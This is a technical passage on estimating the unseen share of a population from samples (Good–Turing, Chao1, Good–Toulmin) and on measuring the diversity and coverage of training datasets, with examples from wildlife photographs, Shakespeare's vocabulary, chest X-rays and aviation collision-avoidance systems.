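The impossibility proofs place no limit on what unseen cases might be like. But if the next case comes from the same random process as the sample, statisticians can use the sample alone to make a good estimate of how likely that case is to belong to a kind the sample lacks.

That probability is called the missing mass. For a target population sampled in the same way as the training data, it equals the unseen share $w$ in the earlier formula for a model's error in use. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

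### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 randomly taken wildlife photographs, each of one animal, and 40 species appear in exactly one photograph each. The obvious estimate of how common a species is, its share of the photographs, is zero for every unseen species, as Gale and Sampson point out.

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive a better answer by leaving out one observation at a time. Set one photograph aside and check whether its species appears among the other 999. It is missing from them exactly when the species occurs once in the whole dataset. Do this for every photograph in turn, and the share that would have been new is

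$$\hat M = \frac{n_1}{n},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of photographs. Here that is 40/1,000, or 4%, so about one in 25 further photographs should show a species that the dataset lacks.

Each check tests a sample of 999 photographs on another random photograph, so the estimate equals, on average, the missing mass of a sample of 999. If species $s$ has probability $p_s$, the average of the estimate is $\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^{n-1}$, and the average missing mass of the full sample is $\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^{n}$. The estimate is therefore too high on average, but by no more than $1/n$, or 0.1 percentage points here.

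The same reasoning works for species with a few photographs. The probability that the next photograph shows a species seen exactly $r$ times is about $(r+1)\,n_{r+1}/n$. If ten species appear twice, about 2% of future photographs will show a species with only one training example. Species with one training example make up 4% of the dataset, so their raw frequencies are about twice as high as they should be.

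### How accurate the estimate is

According to Chatterjee and colleagues, Robbins proved that the expected squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most $1/n$, whatever the distribution. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, found the exact worst case for large samples, about $0.608/n$. For 1,000 photographs that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Skorski also gives a formula for the error under a particular distribution,

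$$\frac{n_1+2n_2}{n^2}-\frac{n_1^2}{n^3},$$

in which $n_1$ and $n_2$ stand for the expected numbers of species seen once and twice. Putting in the observed 40 and 10 gives a typical error of 0.8 points, so the true missing mass is probably between 2.5% and 5.5%.

The missing mass also varies from sample to sample, since two teams who each take 1,000 photographs will miss different species. *On Missing Mass Variance* (2021) puts the largest possible variance of the missing mass at about $0.477/n$, so the standard deviation is at most 2.2 percentage points for 1,000 photographs and 0.22 for 100,000. The probability that the missing mass differs from its mean by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-cn\epsilon^2}$ for some constant $c$, so large deviations become very unlikely as the sample grows.

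The known bounds on the missing mass are tighter below its mean than above it. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) gives a bound below the mean like that of a normal distribution with variance $2n_2/n^2$, where $n_2$ is again the expected count. For the photographs, the probability of falling 1.5 points or more below the mean is at most 0.4%. Values above the mean matter more for safety. For these, *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) gives only a pessimistic bound, under which the probability of exceeding the mean by about 9 points or more is at most 1.3%.

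An estimate that is off by one percentage point is close enough when the missing mass is 20% but useless when it is 0.1%. Favaro and Naulet prove that no estimator can keep the relative error below a fixed level for all distributions. Suppose one species accounts for 0.1% of photographs and all the others are very common. A sample of 1,000 photographs misses that species 37% of the time. The missing mass is then 0.1%, but the Good–Turing estimate is zero because no species appears exactly once in the sample.

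Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, looked for estimators with lower error. They show that the expected missing mass equals

$$\frac{\mathbb E[n_1]}{\binom{n}{1}}-\frac{\mathbb E[n_2]}{\binom{n}{2}}+\frac{\mathbb E[n_3]}{\binom{n}{3}}-\cdots$$

apart from a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Good–Turing keeps only the first term. Keeping the rest removes almost all the bias but leaves the squared error about the same, because most of the error comes from random variation. For the photographs, the second term is only 0.002%.

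The sum can take many equivalent forms, and each gives an estimator with a different variance. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the best, to find a form with a low estimated error for a given sample. They tested it on simulated data with 200 kinds and six types of distribution. The squared error averaged 74% of Good–Turing's with 100 draws, 77% with 200 and 84% with 400. It averaged more than Good–Turing's only for a very uneven distribution with 100 draws, at 103%. Since squared error falls roughly as $1/n$, reducing it by a fifth is equivalent to collecting about a quarter more data. That would help in an expensive survey, but the estimators still need a random sample.

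In some tasks, the missing mass sets a lower limit on a model's error rate. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply Good–Turing to the text used to train language models. They consider arbitrary facts that cannot be predicted from other facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. A calibrated model assigns statements roughly the probability they have in real text, so it must leave some probability for facts absent from its training text. But it cannot distinguish those facts from the far more numerous false statements that look like them. Under some regularity assumptions, it therefore generates falsehoods at a rate close to or above the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If half of them appear once, about half or more of its statements of this type will be false. Further training can lower this rate by making the model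 less calibrated.

### The number of missing kinds

A missing mass of 4% can represent dozens of species or many thousands. A northern forest might have 132 rare species that each account for one photograph in 2,000, while a southern forest has 40,000 rare species that each account for one in a million. All the other species in both forests are common. A sample of 1,000 photographs from either forest would include about 40 species seen only once and have a missing mass of about 4%, but it would miss about 80 species in the north and nearly 40,000 in the south.

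The number of species seen twice helps to distinguish the forests, since it would be about ten in the north and almost certainly zero in the south. The Chao1 estimator, which Chao published in 1984, uses it to set a lower bound on the number of missing kinds $n_0$:

$$n_0 \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{n_1^2}{2n_2}.$$

The bound applies to expected counts, and its derivation is short. Let $\lambda_s$ be the number of times species $s$ should appear in the sample. In the Poisson model, where sightings of each species occur independently at a steady rate, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the expected number of species seen exactly $i$ times as

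$$\mathbb E[n_i]=\sum_s e^{-\lambda_s}\frac{\lambda_s^i}{i!}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\left(\sum_s e^{-\lambda_s}\lambda_s\right)^2 \le \left(\sum_s e^{-\lambda_s}\right)\left(\sum_s e^{-\lambda_s}\lambda_s^2\right)$. In terms of the counts, this is $\mathbb E[n_1]^2\le \mathbb E[n_0]\cdot 2\,\mathbb E[n_2]$, which rearranges to the bound without the factor $(n-1)/n$. The two sides are equal when all species are equally common. With 40 species seen once and ten seen twice, the bound is 80 unseen species, which is right for the northern forest because its rare species all have the same frequency.

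No sample can give a matching upper bound. If the northern forest also contained a million species that together made up 0.01% of photographs, nine in ten samples of 1,000 would include none of them. No calculation on those samples could detect them.

Shakespeare's vocabulary shows how much the two quantities can differ. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 31,534 different words in the known works, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Futility Closet's *What Needs More Words?* (2019) gives the total length as 884,647 words, so the missing mass is about 1.6%. Chao1 gives a lower bound of 23,800 unseen words. Efron and Thisted used more of the counts and estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that are not in the known works. By their estimate, the works are missing more than half of his vocabulary, but fewer than one in 60 words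 in a similar new text would be unseen.

### How far ahead a sample can predict

Between the next observation and the full list of kinds lies a practical question: how many new kinds would a further round of collection find? In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet put it to the statistician R. A. Fisher after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. Orlitsky and colleagues reproduce Corbet's table:

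| Times trapped | Species | Times trapped | Species | Times trapped | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 74 | 7 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

Good and Toulmin later found a simple formula for the answer. Let the new expedition last $t$ times as long as the old one. A species is absent from the old catch with probability $e^{-\lambda_s}$ and present in the new one with probability $1-e^{-t\lambda_s}$. Multiplying the two, expanding in powers of $t$ and substituting the expected counts gives an estimate of

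$$t\,n_1-t^2n_2+t^3n_3-\cdots$$

new species. For two more years, $t=1$, so the estimate is $118-74+44-\cdots+6=75$.

For four more years of trapping, $t=2$, and the estimate from the same table is 8,388 new species, although the table lists only 435. Leaving out the six species trapped 15 times changes the estimate to −188,220. The calculation multiplies the counts by powers of two, which can magnify small accidents in them thousands of times. Chatterjee and colleagues trace the instability to the effect of removing one observation, which barely changes the Good–Turing estimate but can greatly change a long extrapolation.

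Efron and Thisted controlled the later terms by giving them weights that fall towards zero. Futility Closet reports an estimate that a newly discovered set of Shakespeare's works as long as the known ones would contain 11,460 new words, with an expected error below 150. Orlitsky and colleagues obtained such weights by stopping the sum at a random point and averaging over the stopping points, which cancels much of the bias. They also gave the first proof that the method works beyond $t=1$.

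They divide the error by $nt$, the largest possible number of new kinds, and show that the square of the result is at most of order $n^{-1/t}$. For a million observations, ignoring constants, that is 0.001 at $t=2$ and 0.1 at $t=6$. Always guessing $nt/2$ gives at most 0.25, so the method has little advantage over that guess at $t=6$. For a fixed ratio $t$, *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) improves the rate to $n^{-2/(t+1)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and shows that no method can do better. Without further assumptions, accurate prediction is possible only while $t$ is at most of the order of $\log n$, and collecting ten times as much data raises the natural logarithm of $n$ by only 2.3.

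To extrapolate further, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) assumes that the frequencies of rare kinds follow a power law. If the sample contains $S$ kinds, the predicted number of new ones is $S\left((1+t)^{\alpha}-1\right)$, where $\alpha=n_1/S$. For Shakespeare, $\alpha$ is 0.456, and the formula predicts about 11,700 new words in an equally long set of works, close to the earlier estimate. For a set 99 times as long it predicts about 226,000, and the number grows without limit as $t$ increases. That far ahead, the accuracy of the prediction depends mostly on whether the power law holds for words too rare to have appeared in the sample.

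### Samples that are not random

All these estimates require a random sample from the target population, which training data rarely are. Eriksson notes that butterflies of one species cluster together, so days of trapping are more plausibly independent than individual butterflies. Medical images cluster by patient in the same way. Suppose that 100 patients contribute ten scans each and that four diagnoses occur in one patient each. Every diagnosis then appears in at least ten scans, so Good–Turing gives an estimate of zero when applied to scans, but 4% when applied to patients.

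Counting patients instead of scans fixes that error, but no change in the counting can reveal a group that the collection rule excluded. Suppose that a hospital collects 1,000 scans at random from different adult patients, and 40 diagnoses appear once. The estimated missing mass is 4%, which is a sound estimate for adults. The hospital then uses the model on all its patients, a fifth of whom are children. If a diagnosis in a child counts as a different kind from the same diagnosis in an adult, the missing mass among all patients is

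$$0.8\times4\%+0.2\times100\%=23.2\%.$$

At a hospital with no child patients, the same 1,000 scans would leave a missing mass of 4%. The counts are identical in the two hospitals, so, as with $f$ and $g$, any formula that uses only the counts gives the same estimate for both. Collecting more adult scans makes the estimate more misleading: with 100,000 scans it might fall to 0.1%, while the true figure for all patients would be 20.1%. The developers have to get the excluded share from other sources, such as the study's entry criteria and the hospital's admission records.

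In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) prove a related limit for AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep those that pass a check and retrain on them. Good–Turing applied to one batch of output estimates what the current generator could still produce but has not. A low estimate may only mean that the generator is repeating itself. If retraining never widens the range of possible outputs, the system will never make a discovery outside its original range.

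### Rare cases and the choice of kinds

The missing mass weights each unseen kind by how often it occurs, not by how much harm an error on it would do. Suppose a model errs on 2% of familiar scans and each error does 1 unit of harm. Suppose also that 0.1% of scans show an unseen disease, which the model always misses, and that each miss does 100 units of harm. Familiar errors then do about 0.02 units of harm per scan on average, and the missed disease does 0.1, five times as much. A clinic that reads 200,000 scans a year would see 200 cases of the disease.

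The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. The 1,000 photographs have a missing mass of about 4% by species. If only five genera appear once, it is 0.5% by genus, and if every photograph shows a different animal, it is 100% by individual. All three figures are correct, but a developer needs the one whose kinds match the differences that cause the model to fail, and cannot tell from the counts which one that is.

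Many differences between cases, such as a tumour's size or a scan's brightness, are continuous, so there are no natural kinds to count. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) uses distance instead. The missing mass at radius $r$ is the probability that the next case lies further than $r$ from every case in the sample. It is estimated by the share of sampled cases with no other sampled case within $r$. For five tumours measuring 4, 5, 9, 10 and 20 mm, the estimate is 100% at a radius of 0.5 mm, 20% at 2 mm and zero at 10 mm.

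The extended estimate still tracks the missing mass of the sample at hand, with a typical error of at most $\sqrt{7/n}$, or 8.4 percentage points for 1,000 cases. But in many dimensions the missing mass may no longer stay close to its mean. Maurer constructs a population in which nearly all cases lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 and a few lie at its centre. Most pairs of cases on the surface are about 1.4 apart, while the centre is exactly 1 from all of them. If each sampled case covers everything within a distance of 1.2, a sample that includes the centre covers the whole population, while a sample without it covers almost nothing. If half of all samples include the centre, the missing mass is close to zero in those samples and close to 100% in the rest.

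Maurer's results are better for data that vary in only a few independent ways, as images may despite their many pixels. Even then, someone has to choose how to measure the distance between data points. Two chest scans can be nearly identical pixel by pixel but differ in a small tumour.

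## Measuring the diversity and coverage of a dataset

There is no accepted general measure of how much of the possible variation a dataset covers. Developers can compute many numbers called diversity or coverage, but each depends on something they chose beforehand, such as a way to judge similarity or a list of factors. The Good–Turing estimate also depended on what counted as a kind. It therefore helps to check what variation each number measures.

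### Variety inside the dataset

The Vendi Score needs only the dataset and a rule that gives every pair of items a similarity, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely dissimilar ones. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022) and took the idea from ecology, where the diversity of a forest can mean its effective number of species. For $n$ items, put the similarities in an $n\times n$ matrix $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of different species, and the score is

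$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

For two chest scans with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If the scans are completely dissimilar, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. If the scans are identical, the score is 1. If their similarity is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is 1.75, which means the pair is as diverse as 1.75 completely dissimilar scans.

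Rare items add little to the score. If a dataset contains 99 identical adult scans and one completely dissimilar scan of a child, the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01 and the score is 1.06. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the Hill numbers, a family of diversity indices whose order parameter sets how much rare items count. Order 0 counts the non-zero eigenvalues, which gives 2 in this example. But real scans are never exactly alike, so for 100 real scans order 0 would usually give 100, whoever the patients were.

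The Vendi Score can also fall when the data become more spread out. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place three points on a circle and use the cosine of the angle between two points as their similarity. When they move the third point further from the other two, the score drops from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because the score in this example depends on the squares of the similarities, so a pair with a similarity of −0.5 counts as no more different than a pair with +0.5.

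Average distance, another common measure, can score duplicates above evenly spread points. For 16 points in a square, it is largest, at 0.91 of the side, when four points coincide in each corner, and falls to 0.71 when the points are spread evenly. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose that a diversity measure should rise when distances grow, rank any new item above a duplicate, and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three requirements. They constructed two that do, but both are NP-hard to compute and so impractical for large datasets. Even the Vendi Score is slow to compute on large datasets, because the time grows with the cube of the number of items (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

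Even a measure that met all three requirements would describe only the items in the dataset. The hospital's 1,000 scans of adults have the same Vendi Score whether a fifth of its patients are children or none are.

A higher score need not mean better training data either. In *Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space*, Ba, Abolhasani and Pan (2025) trained a language model on text-classification tasks with 500 examples each, taken from the centre of the data, from its outskirts or at random. The outlying examples had the highest average Vendi Score, 1.160, but gave the lowest accuracy, 83.2%. The random examples had a score of 1.151 and gave 84.5% accuracy. This gap in accuracy is no larger than the typical variation between runs, so the result is weak evidence that variety hurts, but it does not support choosing training data by Vendi Score. Ba and colleagues add that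 without knowledge of the unseen data, it is unclear whether a dataset should grow outwards, fill in or shift.

*Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative score based on the distances at which growing clusters of data points merge. The score is a quarter of the sum of the squares of these distances. In tests on eight pairs of artificial point clouds, each with one cloud designed to be more diverse, it ranked all eight pairs correctly, while the Vendi Score ranked seven correctly. For the five tumours of 4, 5, 9, 10 and 20 mm, the merging distances are the gaps between successive sizes, which are 1, 4, 1 and 10 mm, so the score is 118/4, or 29.5. If the largest tumour measured 30 mm instead, the score would rise to 104.5, even though the range of sizes with no examples between 10 mm and the largest tumour would have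 doubled. The higher score may be reasonable as a measure of diversity, but it would mislead a developer who wanted the dataset to cover all tumour sizes.

### Comparison with a reference dataset

Other measures compare the dataset with a second one that stands for the variation it should contain. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which researchers devised to judge image generators. A network called Inception, trained on everyday photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The FID then compares the features' means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ in the dataset $D$ and the reference $R$:

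$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_R-\mu_D\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_D-2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_D)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower distance is better. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the reference, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the dataset, the distance is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2.

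Because the FID uses only means and covariances, it can be low even when a dataset leaves out a small group entirely. Suppose that 99% of the reference scans come from adults, with a feature that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% come from children, with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A dataset of adults alone has an FID of about 0.003 from this reference. A dataset with the right share of children but slightly brighter images, which raise every value by 0.1, has a worse FID of 0.01.

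A measure that is itself called coverage handles this situation better. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) defines it by drawing a ball around each reference case that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference. A case is covered if its ball contains at least one item from the dataset, and coverage is the share of reference cases that are covered. If no adult scan fell near any child's scan, leaving out the children would lower coverage by one percentage point, which is their share of the reference.

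High coverage and high accuracy are different goals. *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (2026) compares methods for replacing a large image collection with a small synthetic one, and finds that the methods differ far more in coverage than in the accuracy of classifiers built from their images. A classifier can learn to tell classes apart without seeing the full range of images in each class, so its accuracy on familiar classes is weak evidence of how much of that range the data contain.

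Under a smoothness assumption, distance to a reference can guarantee a limit on a model's error. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if every test task lies within a distance $r$ of some training task, the error on the test tasks is at most the training error plus $2Lr$, where $L$ is a smoothness constant. The researchers could not compute the distance directly, so they substituted a similarity score between the training and test tasks, which, like the distance, requires access to the test tasks.

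These comparisons can show that variation is missing from a dataset only if the reference contains that variation. A dataset of adults can match a reference of adults perfectly, although both leave out children. Reference measures are useful when a hospital has unlabelled scans from its new patients, which it could also use to estimate Ben-David's divergence. They can't be used for a population that nobody has sampled, because no reference exists.

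### Scanners, patients and accuracy

Even with a suitable reference, a developer needs to know whether a better score leads to a better model. A simple count is sometimes informative. In *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026), a model predicts properties of electro-optic materials, and its success on held-out materials tracked the number of distinct materials in its database, not the number of records. With an early database dominated by one compound, the model beat a simple baseline on one of four held-out materials. With the latest database, it beat the baseline on nine of thirteen. The paper describes this result as consistent with coverage driving generalisation, but not as proof, since other things changed between versions of the database.

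In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) tested a range of measures more systematically. They started with images of handwritten digits in five forms: plain, thinned, thickened, fractured and swollen. They trained models on nine datasets, five with a single form and four that combined plain digits with one other form, and tested every model on 50,000 images with all five forms in equal numbers. Every AUC lay between 0.989 and 0.994, so the task was too easy to separate the training sets by model performance.

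On the digits, the Vendi Score depended heavily on the similarity rule. The thickened digits had the lowest score of the nine sets (13.9) when Sourget and colleagues compared images pixel by pixel, but the highest (10.2) when they compared the directions of edges.

The medical test used PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from one Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner. Removing side views and unsuitable images left 108,076, of which a fifth were held out for testing. No patient had images in both the training and test data. The models had to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. There were five training sets: all the remaining images, two sets limited to one sex each, and two limited to one scanner each.

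| Training set | Images | With pneumothorax | Vendi Score (Inception features) | FID | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Philips scanner | 43,047 | 270 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner | 43,413 | 36 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The Philips images had the highest Vendi Score of the five training sets, higher even than the full collection that contains them, but the model trained on them was the second worst. Sourget and colleagues ranked the training sets by each measure and by AUC and correlated the two rankings. Apart from the FID, no measure based on images or on metadata, such as age and sex, had a correlation above 0.4. A measure of variety in the radiologists' reports had a correlation of 0.8, but its values for the five sets were identical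 to two decimal places.

The rankings in the table give the FID a correlation of 0.7. With only five training sets, a random ranking would do at least that well about 12% of the time. The FID also had an advantage because its reference was the test set.

Sourget and colleagues then asked a radiology resident what makes a collection of chest X-rays diverse. The resident named the scanner first, because manufacturers use different algorithms to reconstruct the image, which changes its texture. The sex differences radiologists learn about concern how common a disease is, not how it looks on an X-ray. The resident considered the severity of disease less important for chest X-rays, which are too coarse to show small findings. This was one person's view, but it suggests that images from a second scanner should be the most valuable addition to a training set.

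In PadChest, adding the Imaging Dynamics images led to a shortcut. Pneumothorax appears in 0.63% of the Philips training images but only 0.08% of the Imaging Dynamics ones, so the scanner alone helps to predict the diagnosis. The model trained on both scanners did conspicuously badly on the three Imaging Dynamics test images that showed pneumothorax. The model trained only on Philips images did better on them. With only three such images, the AUCs are very uncertain.

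The overall AUC of the model trained on everything is stronger evidence. It is 0.796 on the whole test set, but 0.636 among Philips images and 0.525 among Imaging Dynamics images. The overall AUC can be higher than both only because it includes pairs of images from different scanners. To produce these AUCs, the model must have scored a Philips image with pneumothorax above an Imaging Dynamics image without it in at least 95% of such pairs, which a model can do by recognising the scanner.

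The shortcut also casts doubt on the FID's correlation with accuracy. The test set has both scanners, with the same link between scanner and disease as the training data. A training set with both scanners is therefore close to the reference and also lets the model learn a shortcut that works on the test set. On Philips images alone, training on everything gave an AUC of 0.636 and training on Philips images gave 0.607, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. A test at another hospital, where the link between scanner and disease might be absent or reversed, could rank the five training sets differently.

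### Combinations of listed factors

Instead of asking how alike two images are, developers can list the factors that matter and check which combinations of values occur. Software testers call this combinatorial coverage. Let $D^t$ be the set of combinations of $t$ factor values that appear in the data and $U^t$ the set of all valid ones. The coverage is then

$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}.$$

Suppose that ten factors describe a scan and each has four possible values, such as four age bands or four makes of scanner. The factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in total. There are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, combinations of all ten factors. Each scan contains 45 of the 720 pairs of values, so about 30 well-chosen scans can include them all. Those scans would have 100% pairwise coverage but contain less than 0.003% of the full combinations.

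*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) cites evidence that most software faults come from interactions between two, three or four components, so software testers have good reason to test only small combinations. A trained model's errors may not follow this pattern. For example, a model could do well on every pairing of children, a certain scanner and low-dose images, but fail when all three occur together.

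Many of the full combinations may also never occur in practice. The set-difference form avoids counting them by comparing the training data $A$ with data $B$ from the target population:

$$1-\frac{|A^t\cap B^t|}{|B^t|}.$$

This measure is the share of the target's combinations that are missing from the training data. If a new hospital's scans contain 600 of the 720 pairs, and 60 of those 600 are missing from the training data, the result is 10%. Like the FID, this measure requires data from the target.

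Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and which of 25 regions the image falls into on a map that another network had learned from the images. They counted an image as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of values never occurred among the upright digits.

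| Rotation | Uncovered images out of 10,000 | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

Uncovered images were harder at every angle, so the missing pairs help to find difficult cases. But at 90 degrees, more than two-thirds of the images were covered, and the network still got 79% of the covered images wrong. Coverage means only that each pair of an image's listed values appears in the training data, which is a much weaker condition than the image as a whole resembling that data.

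The link between coverage and error also depended on one factor, the region on the learned map, and disappeared when Cody and colleagues left it out. They had made that map using the rotated images. Loops and darkness hardly change when a digit is rotated, so someone who did not expect rotation, and had no rotated images, could easily have chosen only the other three factors and found no gap in coverage.

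Researchers have disagreed about whether such measures predict errors. A 2019 paper by Li and colleagues reported no correlation between a test set's coverage and its number of misclassified natural inputs, and argued that most possible combinations are artificial ones that only an attacker would produce. Cody and colleagues present their results on digits as a rebuttal. But their measure compares two sets of natural images, whereas Li and colleagues criticised coverage of the units inside a network, so both results can be right.

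Cody and Freeman later looked at six small datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer, and found that the set-difference measure was much more useful on some than on others. They tried to improve it by first transforming the features to move the classes further apart. The best transformation helped in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no significant difference in five, and did worse than the original features in three, all from a dataset on varieties of rice.

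### Operating ranges in aviation

Aviation goes furthest in making coverage a formal requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of a machine-learning system to define its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which it should work safely. In its guidance, EASA also asks for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. The data are complete if they include all the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if those combinations appear in the right proportions. The guidance sets no numerical thresholds for either.

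*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check completeness. Its example is a neural network that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The network has five inputs: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins gives 55,296,000 combinations.

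They reduce that number in two steps. First, they leave out the previous advice and treat the other aircraft as flying level, as it did in their simulations, which leaves 192,000 combinations. Second, they remove encounters that cannot end in a near-collision. An aircraft that changes height by at most 3,200 feet per minute can cover 320 feet in six seconds, so with a danger zone of 100 feet, they can ignore height differences above 420 feet when six seconds remain. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are diverging vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations, and they require the data to contain at least one case of each.

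Stefani and colleagues applied the rule to 1.97 million records from earlier simulations. The records included 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure is weak evidence about the collision-avoidance system. But it does show that a dataset can have many records and still cover few combinations. The list of the 74,415 missing combinations is more useful, because engineers can turn them into new simulations.

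The first reduction, which accounts for nearly all of the decrease, is a choice, while the second is based on physics. The count no longer distinguishes encounters with a climbing or descending intruder, so they do not appear in the list of gaps. The percentage also depends on the bins, since doubling the number of bins for each of the three remaining inputs would multiply the combinations by eight. A single record is enough to cover a bin, even if the network gave the wrong advice there. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, and they leave a demonstration on a system with many more parameters to later work.

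In a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) assess representativeness by comparing the data for each input with a target distribution. EASA's guidance mentions the chi-squared test for this purpose, but with so many records the test rejected even an input that matched its target almost perfectly. They instead measured the size of the mismatch using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Cramér's V.

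The records filled 89.65% of the bins for height difference, but most of them lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was much broader. On the scales that Stefani and colleagues propose, the divergence was 1.04, a "fail", and Cramér's V was 0.17, which counts as "good". The divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the target share of a bin and $Q$ the observed share. It is infinite if a bin that should have cases is empty, so they gave empty bins a share of one in a million. An empty bin that should hold 1% of cases then adds 0.09 to the divergence. With a share of one in a billion it would add 0.16, enough on its own to lower the rating from "good" to "moderate".

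The target distribution is a bigger difficulty, because Stefani and colleagues had no records of real encounters to derive it from. They instead assumed a normal distribution for height difference, based on expert judgement, and they acknowledge that the "fail" partly reflects that assumption. They conclude that no single metric is sufficient and propose checking first that every bin contains data, and then that both measures are within tolerance.

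Both papers start from a given operating range. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranges that experts write for complex systems as often incomplete and offers a method to derive a range from recorded data. The method draws a soft boundary around the recorded cases. A simpler approach, the smallest convex shape that encloses all the data, can include regions with no data. In a test with one region of flight conditions deliberately excluded, the convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of the points from that region, while the soft boundary accepted 4%.

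However, a range derived from data cannot be used to find what the data lack because, as Christensen and colleagues state, it leaves out valid conditions that never occurred in the records. For two collision-avoidance systems with known ranges, their derived ranges contained only 59% and 46% of the test points that belonged inside the known ranges. A dataset will always cover most of a range drawn around it, so a developer who measured completeness against such a range would get a high score for any dataset.

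### What a declared list makes visible

Medicine has collections of metrics but no equivalent of the flight envelope. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) assembles 60 metrics for 14 aspects of data quality, with decision trees for choosing among them. One aspect is variety, and its metrics include Hill numbers. The Hill number of order 2 is $1/\sum p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$.

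Becker and colleagues computed a selection of metrics for 21,837 heart recordings from 18,885 patients. The Hill number for sex was 2.00, indicating an even balance, and fell to 1.47 in a subset with 4,000 men and 1,000 women. The number for recording devices was 5.59 and fell to 1.00 in a subset from a single device. The calculated age range was 298 years because the dataset's creators had replaced every age above 99 with 300 to protect privacy. Becker and colleagues set no thresholds for good or bad values and regard comparison between different datasets as an open problem, so the metrics are mainly useful for comparing versions of one dataset.

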